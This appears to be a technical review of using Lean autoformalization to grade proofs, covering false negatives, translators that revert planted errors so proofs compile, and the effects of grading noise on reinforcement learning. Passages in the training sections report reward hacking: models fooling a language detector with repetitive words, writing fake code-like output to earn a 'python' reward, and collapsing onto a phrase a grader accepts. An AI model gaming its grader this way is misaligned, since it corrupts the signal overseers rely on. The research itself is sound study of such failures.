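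Failures to produce valid Lean code have also become much rarer. *Lean-GAP* (2026) tested several systems on 1,966 exercises in graduate algebra. GPT-5 produced a statement that elaborated for 44.1% of them in a single call. Codex, a coding agent built on GPT-5 that could read Lean's error messages and retry, succeeded on 95.5%. Newer models can often succeed without retries. Zhang and colleagues tested models on 227 statements from university textbooks and found that GPT-6 Astra wrote valid code in one attempt for 94.3% and Claude Opus 5.5 for 96.0%, compared with 23.8% for GPT-5.2.

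The improvement depends on using a strong model. *Theory-Scale Auto-Formalization of Logic for Computer Science* (2026) tested models on a whole body of connected definitions and theorems. Even when the models worked as agents, only a few of the strongest nearly eliminated compilation failures.

Whole proofs are harder to translate because one bad line keeps the whole proof from compiling. When Cabral and colleagues had a model translate each proof in one piece, only 14.1% of the 184 proofs compiled after up to five attempts. The most frequent errors were unknown theorem names and failed tactics, which agents can now often fix by searching Mathlib and trying again.

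### Missing definitions and lemmas

Suppose a student writes "by Lemma 4.2 in the lecture notes, b = c". A faithful translation keeps the citation:

```lean
have h2 : b = c := notes_lemma_4_2 h1   -- unknown identifier
```

Proof search cannot make a line compile if it cites a lemma from notes that nobody has formalized. Once somebody states and proves the lemma in Lean, every solution that cites it can pass.

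There is little evidence on this cause. In LeanSide's course, solutions that took uncommon routes failed partly because LeanSide's lemma collection did not cover them, but the researchers did not count these cases separately. *Autoformalization in the Wild* (2025) studied definitions translated into Isabelle, not Lean, and found that undefined items were among the main reasons for failure. It proposed adding the missing definitions to the code afterwards or supplying them in the prompt. No study seems to have measured how many more correct solutions a Lean-based grader accepts with a larger library.

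Models can now write many missing definitions and lemmas themselves, so library gaps should cause fewer rejections of correct solutions too. But a new definition can be wrong, which replaces the gap with a mistranslation that affects every solution using it.

### Mistranslated statements

*Autoformalization with Large Language Models* (2022), an early and still widely cited study of translation errors, examined 150 translations of competition problems into Isabelle by Codex, an OpenAI language model. The most common fault, in 46 of them, was a failure to match an informal concept with its formal counterpart, such as "the greatest possible value" with Isabelle's function for a maximum. Another 15 needed a definition that Isabelle lacked. Yanahama and Sannai (2026), in *Lean Atlas*, describe the study as an analysis of 150 failures, but 38 of the 150 translations were perfect.

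Wrong types often cause trouble in Lean. Yanahama and Sannai give the example of "3/2 = 1.5". Without a type annotation, Lean can treat the numbers as natural numbers, for which 3/2 is 1, and the translation may assert that 3/2 = 1. That statement is provable, so it could lead to a false acceptance.

Other mistranslations make a true theorem false. One of the textbook statements that Zhang and colleagues used says that a nonempty set of real n × n matrices contains the identity if it is closed under products and inverses. In simplified form, their agent wrote:

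```lean
theorem one_mem (n : ℕ) (G : Set (Matrix (Fin n) (Fin n) ℝ))
    (hne : G.Nonempty)
    (hmul : ∀ A ∈ G, ∀ B ∈ G, A * B ∈ G)
    (hinv : ∀ A ∈ G, A⁻¹ ∈ G) : 1 ∈ G := by
  sorry
```

This translation contains a mistake that is easy to miss. The three human reviewers gave the translation 10, 5 and 2 points out of 10. The usual proof takes a matrix A in the set and multiplies it by its inverse to get the identity. But Mathlib defines the inverse of a non-invertible matrix to be 0, so the set containing only the zero matrix meets all the hypotheses without containing the identity. Lean would therefore reject the usual proof.

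The agent, which used GPT-5.2, produced code that compiled for 198 of the 227 statements. Two model judges accepted 131 of these as faithful. Human reviewers read the other 67 and confirmed that 54 had changed the meaning of the original statement, which is 27% of the 198.

Compiler feedback helps agents produce valid code, but it also caused part of the problem. When GPT-5.2 could see Lean's errors, the number of statements that compiled rose from 54 to 203, but the number that compiled without satisfying the judges rose from 9 to 76. An agent can get rid of an error by changing what the statement says. When GPT-5.2 could also search Mathlib, the 76 fell to 57. With compiler feedback, the judges accepted 83% of the translations that took one or two steps but only 12% of those that took 19 to 24.

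The newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, did far better. GPT-5.2, now the only judge, rejected 54 of their compiled translations, but a review by two other model runs classified only four of those as real translation errors, or about 1% of all the translations that compiled. The true rate is probably higher, because the review missed about one error in six when tested against human labels, did not cover translations the judge had accepted, and relied partly on Opus 5.5 to review its own translations. The models may also have seen the textbooks in training. Even so, a fall from 27% to a few percent would be a large improvement.

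It also creates a new problem for pipelines that use a model to screen translations before the proof search. The reviewers attributed most of the 54 rejections to mistakes by the judge, GPT-5.2, which rejected unfamiliar but equivalent formulations and in one case gave essentially identical translations 10 and 2 points. Lean proved nine pairs of translations equivalent that the judge had graded differently. A screen like this would discard about one statement in ten, nearly always wrongly, and lose every correct solution to those problems, so it needs upgrading along with the translator.

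### What writers leave unsaid

Some losses begin when the text omits information that Lean requires. *StepFun-Formalizer* (2025) had two Lean experts examine 100 machine-written statements, and one recurring error involved objects whose type the problem never specifies. Readers rarely need to be told the type. Students in LeanSide's course also left it out when they wrote about matrices.

Reading a sentence without its context causes similar trouble. One proof in *ProofFlow*'s collection contains the phrase "we get (r√3/2)² + (r/2 − 1)² = 1". Read alone, this means that the equation holds for every r, which is false, since the left side is 3 at r = 2. The pipeline classified the sentence as an error in the original text. But the equation looks like the condition for a certain point to lie on a circle, which the writer then uses to find r. If so, most readers would follow the argument easily,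 and a translation that included the condition would make the step true.

Other sentences that *ProofFlow* flagged do contain mistakes. One equates two algebraic expressions although the left side is three times the right. Another uses a quadratic to prove an inequality about vectors but omits the case where one of the vectors is zero and the quadratic disappears. A strict marker might deduct a point for this omission, so whether Lean's rejection is a false negative depends on the pass mark.

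Better translators remove fewer of the losses caused by defective or ambiguous problem statements. Zhang and colleagues flagged 18 of their 227 textbook statements as false as written or missing context. Of the 54 rejected translations by the newest models, the review traced 18 at least partly to a defective or ambiguous statement and only four to the translator. With weaker translators, such cases were a small part of a much larger number of rejections.

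A stronger model can often guess what the student meant, as a human reader does. Guessing is harmless when the student left out a convention that everyone in the course uses, but risky when the student should have stated the missing condition, because the translation then contains a better proof than the student wrote.

The repair procedure can measure how many correct solutions are lost to ambiguity. Whenever an expert's statement or translation gets a solution accepted, the expert records whether the original text was clear or they had to choose a reading. If they had to choose for 5 of the 18 statement repairs and 7 of the 21 translation repairs, ambiguity accounts for 12 of the 300 correct solutions, or four percentage points of the 20% false-negative rate. The easiest way to recover these solutions may be to rewrite the problems and tell students which conventions to state.

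## Whether the proof that passes is the proof that was submitted

A pipeline can lower its false-negative rate by letting the translator change steps that fail to compile, or by having a prover look for its own proof of the theorem when the whole translation fails. Correct solutions that Lean would otherwise have rejected then pass, but flawed ones pass too, because Lean checks only that the theorem has a proof.

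### A lower false-negative rate from a worse grader

Suppose experts have judged 100 proofs correct and 100 flawed, and every theorem involved is true. Pipeline F translates each proof as written and rejects it if any step fails. Pipeline R does the same, but when a translation fails, its prover tries the theorem from scratch and succeeds 80% of the time. The counts are invented:

| | F (faithful) | R (repairs) |
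|---|---|---|
| Correct proofs accepted | 75 | 95 |
| Correct proofs rejected | 25 | 5 |
| Flawed proofs accepted | 5 | 81 |
| Flawed proofs rejected | 95 | 19 |

Because of its prover, R accepts 20 of the 25 correct proofs that F rejects, but also 76 of the 95 flawed ones. R looks better than F on false-negative rate alone (5% versus 25%), but its false-acceptance rate is 81%, compared with 5% for F.

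R has not verified any more of the submitted arguments than F. With F, 94% of the accepted proofs are correct (75 of 80). With R, 54% are correct (95 of 176), only slightly more than the 50% in the whole batch. Among rejected proofs, 21% are correct with either method (25 of 120 with F and 5 of 24 with R). A stronger prover would make R a worse grader, because most of the additional proofs R accepted would be flawed.

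Lean's logic allows all of this. *Does the Proof Prove It That Way?* (Mao, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) explains that Lean treats any two proofs of the same statement as interchangeable, a principle called proof irrelevance. The paper's example is Euclid's theorem that a triangle with two equal angles has two equal sides. Euclid argues by contradiction and constructs an extra point. A much shorter Lean proof flips the triangle over and compares it with itself. That proof is valid, but it wouldn't reveal a mistake in Euclid's construction.

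The same thing can happen without a fallback like R's. If a solution derives b from a and then c from b, a strong prover may prove c directly from a. *FaithSieve* points out that this leaves both of the solution's steps unchecked.

### Planting errors in correct proofs

In June 2026 Gui and colleagues tested whether translators preserve errors. They started with correct proofs for the 244 test problems of miniF2F and for MATH-500, where they added the known answer to each problem so that there was something to prove. They then made one small edit at a time, which changed a number, reversed a symbol such as ≤ or +, or deleted the justification for a claim but kept the claim. Of the 2,637 edits, 1,595 were in the proofs and the rest in the problem statements. Seven models translated the edited texts into Lean.

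The earlier example of the wrong equation 2x = 16 is one of theirs. In Lean, a faithful translation of that proof would be:

```lean
example (x : ℝ) (h : 2 * x + 3 = 17) : x = 7 := by
  have h1 : 2 * x = 16 := by linarith   -- fails
  linarith
```

Lean rejects this at the `have` line. The last line would compile anyway, because `linarith` can work from `h` and ignore the wrong equation. If the translator writes 14 in place of 16, the whole proof compiles. It also compiles if the translator leaves the equation out:

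```lean
example (x : ℝ) (h : 2 * x + 3 = 17) : x = 7 := by
  linarith
```

Gui and colleagues call an output faithful if it contains the edited value, reverted if it contains the original one, and unclear if it contains neither. Their two rates leave out the unclear outputs:

faithful rate = faithful / (faithful + reverted)

reverted rate = reverted / (faithful + reverted)

For a deleted justification, an output is faithful if it leaves the claim unproved or assumes it, and reverted if it supplies a proof.

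Five of the models, four small Lean provers and Gemini 3.1 Pro, were not designed to translate proofs. Their faithful rate on number and symbol edits inside proofs averaged only 6.3%. Of the two specialized systems, ProofBridge (*ProofBridge*, 2025), which translates a theorem and its proof together, reached 41.8%, and ProofFlow, a step-by-step pipeline, reached 26.1%.

The unclear outputs matter a great deal here. Each model translated 1,274 proofs with a number or symbol edit, and the published counts add up as follows:

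| Model | Kept the edit | Restored the original | Unclear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimina-Prover-RL-1.7B | 10 | 154 | 1,110 |
| Kimina-Prover-Distill-8B | 15 | 342 | 917 |
| DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B | 43 | 530 | 701 |
| Goedel-Prover-V2-8B | 43 | 535 | 696 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 17 | 292 | 965 |
| ProofBridge | 254 | 359 | 661 |
| ProofFlow | 254 | 748 | 272 |

ProofBridge and ProofFlow kept the same number of edits, 20% of the total. ProofBridge has a higher faithful rate only because more of its outputs were unclear. The other five models together kept 2% of the edits.

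Many unclear outputs finish the proof with one powerful tactic and never write the edited value. If such an output compiles, a grader passes the damaged proof just as it would after a reversion. It is therefore worth asking how often Lean accepted the translations before and after the edits. For number edits inside proofs, the shares that compiled were:

| Model | miniF2F, original | miniF2F, edited | MATH-500, original | MATH-500, edited |
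|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 46.3% | 48.5% | 58.0% | 57.9% |
| ProofBridge | 37.3% | 36.1% | 33.2% | 33.9% |
| ProofFlow | 26.6% | 17.4% | 27.4% | 19.6% |

Lean accepted Gemini's translations of damaged proofs about as often as those of intact ones. A grader built this way would reject 42% of the MATH-500 reference solutions and would be almost useless for detecting damaged proofs. ProofFlow's acceptance rate fell by about a third on damaged proofs, so it would probably make a better grader than ProofBridge despite its lower faithful rate. The small provers' rates rose in some cases and fell in others. These comparisons are rough because some edits leave a proof valid and some translations compile with the wrong statement.

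Adding a model judge barely helped. The judge compared each Lean statement and proof with the text the translator had received. On miniF2F, 17.2% of Gemini's translations of the original proofs both compiled and passed the judge, compared with 17.0% after the number edits.

Models followed edits to the problem statement more often. On miniF2F, ProofBridge's faithful rate for these edits was about 80%. Gemini still restored the original statement in 73–86% of the identifiable cases, perhaps because these well-known problems were in its training data. The same could happen when a teacher changes a number in a textbook exercise.

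The deleted justifications are harder to interpret. On miniF2F, the models filled the gap in 57–86% of identifiable cases, but Gui and colleagues counted even a one-line proof as a reversion. A proof with gaps can't compile unless something fills them, so a grader that never filled a gap would reject nearly every proof. Mao and colleagues argue that complete faithfulness is impossible for this reason.

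### How far these results apply

Gemini 2.5 Flash assigned the labels, but they seem reliable. One of the researchers checked 150 by hand, and only two looked wrong. The choice of translators is a bigger limitation. Six of the seven systems used models of 8 billion parameters or fewer to write the Lean code, and newer models have overtaken Gemini 3.1 Pro. Gui and colleagues also ran ProofBridge without its retrieval component, which looks up similar Lean proofs.

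The prompt asked for Lean code that compiles and did not tell the models to preserve mistakes. The edits were also unusually easy to undo, because one wrong number in an otherwise correct proof looks like a typo, whereas a student's real mistake usually carries through to later lines. Guo and colleagues found unfaithful translations for 22 of 117 wrong steps in LeanSide's course, where the prompt did tell the translator to preserve mistakes. In 12 of those 22, a compiler-guided loop had corrected a small error.

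Each model in the main experiment produced one output per input, but a practical grader would let the translator try again. A faithful translation of a wrong step can't compile, so retrying until Lean accepts favours versions without the error. When ProofBridge had eight attempts at each intact proof, the share of miniF2F problems with a version that compiled rose from 38% to 87%. Gui and colleagues tested retries only on intact proofs, but the same retries would reduce false negatives and probably also let through more damaged proofs. *LeanPRM* hid Lean's output from its proof-writing model for this reason.

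### The same proof in different words

Gui and colleagues also had two language models reword each correct proof, either freely or as numbered steps, without changing the mathematics. They counted a translation as successful if it compiled and a model judge found both the statement and the proof faithful. DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B succeeded on 1.2% of the miniF2F problems in the original wording and on 12.7% in one of the rewordings. ProofBridge's success rate fell from 21.3% to 17.6%. It was higher than Gemini's on the original wording but lower on all four rewordings.

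A false-negative rate measured on tidy reference solutions may therefore not apply to students who write differently. But much of the variation is random. When ProofBridge translated the same miniF2F text twice, one translation succeeded and the other failed 18.4% of the time, compared with 20.1% for two different wordings. An evaluator should still include several writing styles in the sample.

### When proving the theorem is enough

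Miranda's view, that people should judge the statement and leave the proof to Lean, works well when somebody wants to know whether a theorem is true. *Resolution of Erdős Problem #728* (2026) describes a case from January 2026 in which Aristotle, an AI system that writes Lean proofs, received an informal argument from GPT-5.2 Pro and produced a formal proof for a problem to which nobody had found an earlier solution. It doesn't matter how closely the formal proof follows GPT's argument. The statement did need human attention, because the published version of the problem was vague.

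In another Erdős problem, the informal argument contained an error that the Lean proof did not. *Optimal bounds for an Erdős problem on matching integers to distinct multiples* (van Doorn, Li and Tang, 2026) started from a proof by ChatGPT. Part of it needed a rule that assigns a different pair of multiples to each number in a set, but in one case ChatGPT's rule could assign the same pair to two numbers. Aristotle still produced a complete Lean proof. The researchers discovered the error only afterwards and were confused, since Lean had already accepted the result. They translated the Lean code back into ordinary mathematics and found that Aristotle had substituted a different rule that worked.

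This was an excellent outcome for research, because the theorem is true and the published paper uses Aristotle's rule. But if someone had used the same process to grade ChatGPT's draft, it would have passed with a real error in it.

A repair like this does no harm if only the final answer counts, but it undermines a training reward meant to assess the submitted reasoning. With a reward of 1 for passing, correct proofs receive 0.70 more on average than flawed ones under pipeline F (0.75 against 0.05), but only 0.14 more under R, although R has far fewer false negatives.

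### Holding the pipeline to the argument

A more faithful translator would avoid the false negatives caused by what *FaithformBench* (2026) calls "error induction", in which the translator turns a valid step into a false Lean statement. But faithfulness conflicts with accepting correct solutions when a correct argument is hard to formalize and another proof of the same theorem is easy.

Mao and colleagues built a system, Pistis, that restricts how the prover can fill gaps. It divides a proof into pieces that each make one claim, translates every claim, and requires the Lean proof to establish the claims in the original order. Any proposition the text cites must appear before the step that uses it. Scripts check the division, the order and the citations, and human experts check the translations. On 92 propositions from Euclid's *Elements*, Pistis exposed two wrong citations in the translated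 text. It also refuted an AI-written proof by showing that a supposed right angle was not one. Because it needs experts, the method is impractical for grading thousands of solutions, and it has so far been used only for Euclidean geometry.

*FaithSieve* automates the checks and reports both kinds of error against expert labels. It selects suspicious steps, translates them separately, and uses Lean's result only if a model judges the translation faithful. A failed proof search counts as inconclusive, and a language model can still make the final decision, so this isn't a strict formalize-then-check grader. The table compares it with GPT-5.4 reading the proofs on its own:

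| | GPT-5.4 alone | *FaithSieve* with GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Olympiad: correct proofs rejected | 33 of 153 (22%) | 14 of 153 (9%) |
| Olympiad: flawed proofs accepted | 8 of 197 (4%) | 8 of 197 (4%) |
| University: correct proofs rejected | 22 of 130 (17%) | 9 of 130 (7%) |
| University: flawed proofs accepted | 4 of 70 (6%) | 6 of 70 (9%) |

Here false negatives fell by more than half with little or no increase in false acceptances. Much of the benefit depended on the faithfulness check. When the researchers loosened it, the system's accuracy on olympiad proofs fell from 93.7% to 86.3%, below the 88.3% that GPT-5.4 achieved alone. Even before it was loosened, the check accepted 13 of 20 translations that human experts considered unfaithful. The whole system also used about 137 times as many tokens as a single reading by GPT-5.4.

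### What to report beside the false-negative rate

The false-acceptance rate must be measured on flawed proofs of true theorems. A wrong final answer usually produces a false Lean statement, which even pipeline R would reject. If half of the 100 flawed proofs had wrong answers, R's false-acceptance rate would appear to be about 41% instead of 81%, even though R would replace bad reasoning just as often when the theorem is true.

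The evaluator can also plant errors, as Gui and colleagues did. The evaluator takes correct proofs that the pipeline accepted, inserts an error into each, has an expert confirm that the error invalidates the argument, and runs the edited proofs again. The pipeline should accept almost none of them. The evaluator should report the share accepted, along with the faithful, reverted and unclear outputs as fractions of all the edits. The faithful rate alone would make ProofBridge look much better than ProofFlow, even though both kept the same number of edits.

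A pipeline that can fall back on its own proof should record when it does so. R's results on the 100 correct proofs would then be listed as 75 verified as written, 20 whose theorems were proved another way, and 5 rejected. Someone who only needs to know whether the theorems are true can use the 5% false-negative rate, but a teacher grading the submitted proofs needs the 25% rate.

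## What false negatives cost in reinforcement learning

Rejecting a correct solution during training makes the model less likely to write that kind of solution again, whereas a student could recognize the error and ignore it.

In reinforcement learning from a pass-or-fail reward, a language model attempts many problems, a grader gives each attempt a 1 or a 0, and the training program adjusts the model to make rewarded attempts more likely. Group-based methods such as GRPO (group relative policy optimization) compare several attempts at the same problem. Each attempt has an advantage, which is its reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation:

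advantage = (reward − average) / standard deviation.

If two of eight attempts pass, the average reward is 0.25, so the passes have an advantage of +0.75 and the failures −0.25 before scaling. Training makes attempts with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. If all eight attempts get the same reward, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem.

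### When random rejection only slows learning

Let p be the model's success rate, a the false-acceptance rate and b the false-negative rate. A correct attempt passes with probability 1 − b and an incorrect one with probability a, so

expected reward = p(1 − b) + (1 − p)a = a + p(1 − a − b).

With a false positive rate of a = 0.05 and a false negative rate of b = 0.20, the expected reward rises from 0.05 for a model that is always wrong to 0.80 for one that is always right. The factor 1 − a − b, here 0.75, is the difference between the average rewards of correct and incorrect attempts.

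Using a simplified model of GRPO, Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026) show in *Rate or Fate?* that a language model improves until all its attempts are correct if this factor is positive, doesn't improve if it is zero, and gets worse if it is negative. A grader that never accepts wrong solutions could therefore reject 90% of correct ones at random and still train the model, only more slowly.

The slowdown is greatest late in training. In the same analysis, the share of wrong attempts after t steps eventually falls in proportion to 1/t² without false negatives, but only in proportion to 1/t with them. Cutting the remaining errors to a tenth would take about three times as many steps without false negatives and ten times as many with them. When nearly every attempt is correct, most of the zero rewards are false negatives. They keep the standard deviation of the rewards high, which shrinks the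 penalty for the rare real mistake.

Real training runs also end, and many penalize the model for moving too far from its starting point. In *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies, Gupta and Joshi (2026) conclude that under these conditions random errors can lower final accuracy as well as slow learning. Rad and colleagues tested their theory by randomly flipping the verdicts of unit tests on Python tasks. According to the survey, with 1 − a − b = 0.3 the model scored 16.0 when most errors were false negatives and 14.6 when most were false acceptances, compared with 20.8 for clean rewards.

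### Groups without a single reward

Suppose the model makes eight attempts at a problem, each with a 25% chance of being correct, and the grader never accepts a wrong one. Each attempt earns a reward with probability 0.25(1 − b), so the chance that the group contains at least one reward is

1 − [1 − 0.25(1 − b)]⁸.

| False-negative rate | Groups with at least one reward | Attempts needed to get back to 90% |
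|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | 8 |
| 0.5 | 66% | about 17 |
| 0.8 | 34% | about 45 |

Easy problems lose few groups this way, but if all eight attempts are correct and b = 0.2, there is an 83% chance that the grader rejects at least one. The model then learns from a difference unrelated to correctness. Over many groups, these errors cancel out if they are random.

False negatives don't average out if they recur on every attempt at a problem. If the false negative rate b is 0.5 because the autoformalizer mistranslates half of the problems, those problems never produce a reward, however many attempts are made. Only 45% of groups are then usable, compared with 66% if the errors were independent across attempts. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) similarly distinguishes, for code tests, noise that is redrawn on every attempt and averages out from errors that persist for a task.

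In *TinyV*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2025) measured the loss of usable groups in real training runs. Their grader was Prime Verifier, a rule-based program that compares final answers with an answer key, so these results don't involve Lean. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on 5,000 hard problems with eight attempts at each, and had language models recheck the rejected answers. Early in training, Prime Verifier rejected every attempt on 50% of the problems. The recheck lowered that figure to 35%, so the model had found the correct answer to about three in ten of the problems on which Prime Verifier rejected every attempt.

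Xu and colleagues also report that 38.5% of 226,000 rejected responses in a separate collection were correct. This figure leaves out accepted responses, so it is not a false-negative rate. The correct responses were usually rejected over differences in language, formatting or notation, such as an interval in place of an inequality. A Lean-based grader would fail on different solutions, but it could waste groups in the same way.

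### When the grader favours one style

Suppose every attempt at a problem is correct. Half use algebra, which the pipeline rejects 10% of the time, and half use a geometric argument, which it rejects 60% of the time. The average reward is 0.90 for the algebraic solutions, 0.40 for the geometric ones, and 0.65 for the whole group. Before scaling, the algebraic solutions therefore have an average advantage of +0.25 and the geometric ones −0.25, so training moves the model towards algebra.

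The bias is harder to see when some attempts are wrong. If half are wrong and the grader rejects all of those, the group average is 0.325. Correct algebraic solutions then have an advantage of +0.575 and correct geometric ones +0.075, so training still encourages both. Once the model succeeds on more than about 62% of its attempts, the group average exceeds 0.40, the acceptance rate for correct geometric solutions, and training starts to discourage them.

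As the model abandons geometry, the measured false-negative rate falls from 35% to 10%. The training log would therefore show improvement even if the model had not become any better at mathematics.

A grader that rejected 35% of both styles would have the same overall rate at the start and no such bias. Rates by style are therefore more informative than the overall rate. Rates for each subject are useful for a different reason. Because each group contains attempts at a single problem, training never compares calculus solutions directly with number theory solutions. If the pipeline rejects most correct calculus solutions, the model gets fewer usable groups in calculus and learns less of it. Such differences are realistic, since the autoformalizer in *JURY-RL* produced valid Lean statements for 97% of miniF2F problems but only 67% of AIME 2025 problems, which are harder.

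Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, tested what happens when a grader rejects some kinds of correct answers more than others. They trained two small models on sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756, with a grader that compared answers instead of using Lean. With accurate rewards, the success rate rose from about 20% to 90%. When the grader rejected every correct answer that used a common formatting command, the models first stopped using the command and then learned the arithmetic, so they took longer to reach a similar final score.

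They also tried rejecting every answer written in English, which made the initial false-negative rate almost 100%. Qwen learned to answer in Chinese. OLMo kept using English but inserted repetitive words that made the language detector misclassify its answers. Both models then improved at arithmetic.

This is reassuring about final accuracy, but the models could avoid rejection easily, because changing the format or language of a sum doesn't change the calculation. A Lean-based grader might similarly train a model to state the type of every symbol, which would be harmless. But the grader could do real harm if it rejected the natural argument for a problem and accepted only a long calculation in coordinates. Egashira and colleagues also point out that if a grader rejects everything in a domain, the model can't learn to avoid the rejections, and its progress there stalls.

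False acceptances did much more damage in the same experiments. When the grader rewarded any output containing the word "python", one model started writing code-like text with made-up results, and its final success rate was 0.6% instead of 85.6%.

### How much error training tolerates

Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment in which Lv and colleagues reversed the rewards for 40% of the questions. Qwen2.5-7B still improved from 4.8% to 72.0% on MATH-500, and it reached 75.9% with accurate rewards. But Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when only 30% were reversed, although the theory predicts slower learning rather than collapse.

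Other researchers put wrong answers into the answer key, which makes the grader reject the right answer and reward a wrong one. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) used the model's own most common wrong answer. With up to 30% of the key wrong, results mostly stayed close to those with a clean key. Qwen's results on mathematics and science held up with 70% wrong, while Llama's results, and Qwen's on graph problems, deteriorated at 50%. *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) reached a more pessimistic conclusion. According to the survey, its accuracy fell by 1.5 points with 10% of the labels wrong and by 9.8 with all of them wrong. Five newer training algorithms, including DAPO and Dr. GRPO, did no better than ordinary GRPO.

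The results with Qwen on MATH-500 are weak evidence that grading errors are harmless. Gupta and Joshi report that random rewards raised the score of Qwen2.5-Math-7B by 21.4 points, while correct rewards raised it by 29.1. The test problems may have been in the model's training data, since it could complete 54.6% of them when given the first 60% of their text. Of the 46 studies in the survey that trained a model, 44 used a Qwen model.

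### Lean and other formal checks in training

Of these training experiments, the one in *JURY-RL* is the closest to Lean-based grading. For each of 7,500 competition problems, the model wrote eight solutions, and the pipeline tried to prove the most common answer in Lean. If it succeeded, every solution with that answer got a reward. *JURY-RL* compared Lean's verdicts with the known answers, not with human grades. The pipeline accepted 88.0% of the right answers, a false-negative rate of 12%. Of the answers it accepted, 84.5% were right.

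They also varied the number of verification attempts. The pipeline accepted only about 30% of the right answers with one attempt and nearly 90% with 16, but the trained models ended up with similar accuracy. This supports the view that false negatives mostly slow training, at least when the system has a good substitute reward for unproved answers. However, this grader based rewards only on the final answer, so it could not favour algebra over geometry. The experiment therefore can't show what happens when a whole-proof grader favours one kind of reasoning over another.

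*JURY-RL* also saves its verification results, because Lean initially added about 200 seconds to training steps that otherwise took 100. But if a correct answer fails verification by chance, the saved result makes it fail again whenever the model repeats it.

In *Pushing the Boundaries of Natural Reasoning*, Cao, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained models to mix ordinary reasoning with Python code that ran formal checks, often using z3, a program that tests whether logical conditions can all hold together. The models read the results and could correct themselves. The reward depended on the final answer and the format of the response, not on whether each check passed, so a model could still be rewarded if it translated a step into code incorrectly. Their 7B model averaged 51.9% on six benchmarks, compared with 37.0% for a model trained on the same data without formal checks.

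An earlier version of Cao and colleagues' training data required a check after every step, which hurt the models' mathematics. Instead of adding A and B, a model would use z3 to confirm that A + B = C. Performance improved when the researchers let the models calculate directly and use formal checks where they helped. The models had adapted to the checking procedure to the detriment of their mathematics, and a grader that favours one style carries the same risk.

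Counting every check towards the reward would have been risky. The checks refuted 39.3% of the steps in solutions with right answers, compared with 52.4% in solutions with wrong answers. Cao and colleagues attribute these failures to faulty reasoning, but some are probably translation errors. If each step independently had a 39.3% chance of failing, only about 8% of five-step solutions would pass. *Learning to Generate Formally Verifiable Step-by-Step Logic Reasoning via Structured Formal Intermediaries* (2026) gives full reward only when every step passes, but the model writes its own structured version of each step, so it can learn to write steps that the checker handles well. *Learning to Prove, Not Just to Answer* (2026) likewise trains models to construct verifiable proofs for logic problems.

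### Remedies

The simplest remedy is to abstain on unproved solutions by leaving them out of the group. But if the grader leaves out every solution it rejects, only passes remain, all with a reward of 1, so every advantage is zero. Abstention therefore works only if the group also contains solutions that there is good reason to mark wrong, such as those whose answers don't match the answer key.

*JURY-RL* compared four ways of handling a problem when Lean could not prove the most common answer. The table shows average scores on nine benchmarks, with training on known answers for comparison:

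| If Lean proves nothing | Qwen3-1.7B | Llama-3.2-3B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Give every solution 0 | 33.5 | 30.6 | 43.2 |
| Reward a random answer | 30.1 | 27.8 | 37.0 |
| Reward the most common answer | 28.3 | 30.6 | 34.2 |
| Use ResZero | 35.4 | 31.9 | 43.9 |
| *Known answers throughout* | 35.6 | 31.5 | 43.9 |

Giving every solution 0, which amounts to abstaining on the whole problem, scored 0.7 to 1.9 points lower than ResZero. ResZero slightly penalizes the unproved majority answer and scores the other answers by how often they agree with one another. For example, if four solutions give one answer, three give another and one gives a third, the rewards are about −0.003, +0.086 and −0.248. If the majority was right and Lean failed to prove it, ResZero rewards three wrong solutions. The method did well on average, but it would be a poor choice for problems where most unproved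 majority answers are right.

A second model can recheck the answers that the first grader rejects. Xu and colleagues trained a 1.5B language model to do this, and using it added about 6% to the computation needed for training. With it, Qwen2.5-7B's average score on four benchmarks rose from 51.8% to 54.5%. Nearly all of the gain came from a benchmark of answers that are hard to verify, where the score rose from 58.6% to 68.7%. The score rose by one point on MATH and fell by about one on AMC. The gain on ordinary problems would probably be smaller, because they chose training problems on which Prime Verifier made mistakes.

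The second grader also accepts some incorrect solutions. Suppose it passes 80% of the correct solutions that Lean rejected and 10% of the incorrect ones. If Lean alone rejects 40% of correct solutions (b = 0.40) and accepts 2% of incorrect ones (a = 0.02), the combined rates are b = 0.08 and a = 0.118, and the factor 1 − a − b rises from 0.58 to 0.80. But if Lean rejects only 5% of correct solutions, the factor falls from 0.93 to 0.87, and the second grader makes the reward worse. *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) similarly found that a grader for code could accept most correct programs and still provide poor training rewards. A learned grader may also have weaknesses that the model can exploit. Gupta and Joshi describe a case in which 94% of a model's outputs became the phrase "Thought Process:", which the grader had been accepting.

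Another option is to give a bonus for passing Lean and no penalty for failing, so a correct answer might receive 1 and a Lean proof another 0.5. In group-based training, though, subtracting the group's average reward turns a missing bonus into a penalty. With the two styles above, algebra would average 1.45 and geometry 1.20, for advantages of +0.125 and −0.125. This halves the bias but doesn't remove it. Setting negative advantages to zero wouldn't remove it either, because making algebra more likely leaves less probability for geometry. It would also stop the model from learning directly from its mistakes. A problem that asks only for a proof has no final answer on which to base the basic reward.

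If the error rates are known, the training program can correct for them by replacing the reward r with

(r − a) / (1 − a − b).

With a false positive rate of a = 0.05 and a false negative rate of b = 0.20, the corrected reward is 1.27 for a pass and −0.07 for a failure. These rewards average 1 for correct solutions and 0 for incorrect ones. The program has to apply the correction after the usual scaling, because dividing by the standard deviation would cancel it. If b were 0.85, the reward for a pass would be 9.5, and a few lucky passes could dominate the training.

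Gupta and Joshi report encouraging results for corrections for grading errors. Cai and colleagues estimated the false-negative rate during training by sending about 10% of rejections to a small second grader. When they made the main grader reject certain formats, a correction using only this rate raised the score from 20.4 to 31.2. With real graders, the gain was only 1.2 to 2.8 points. The correction failed when the wrong labels followed the model's own mistakes, even when it used the true error rates. None of these tests used Lean.

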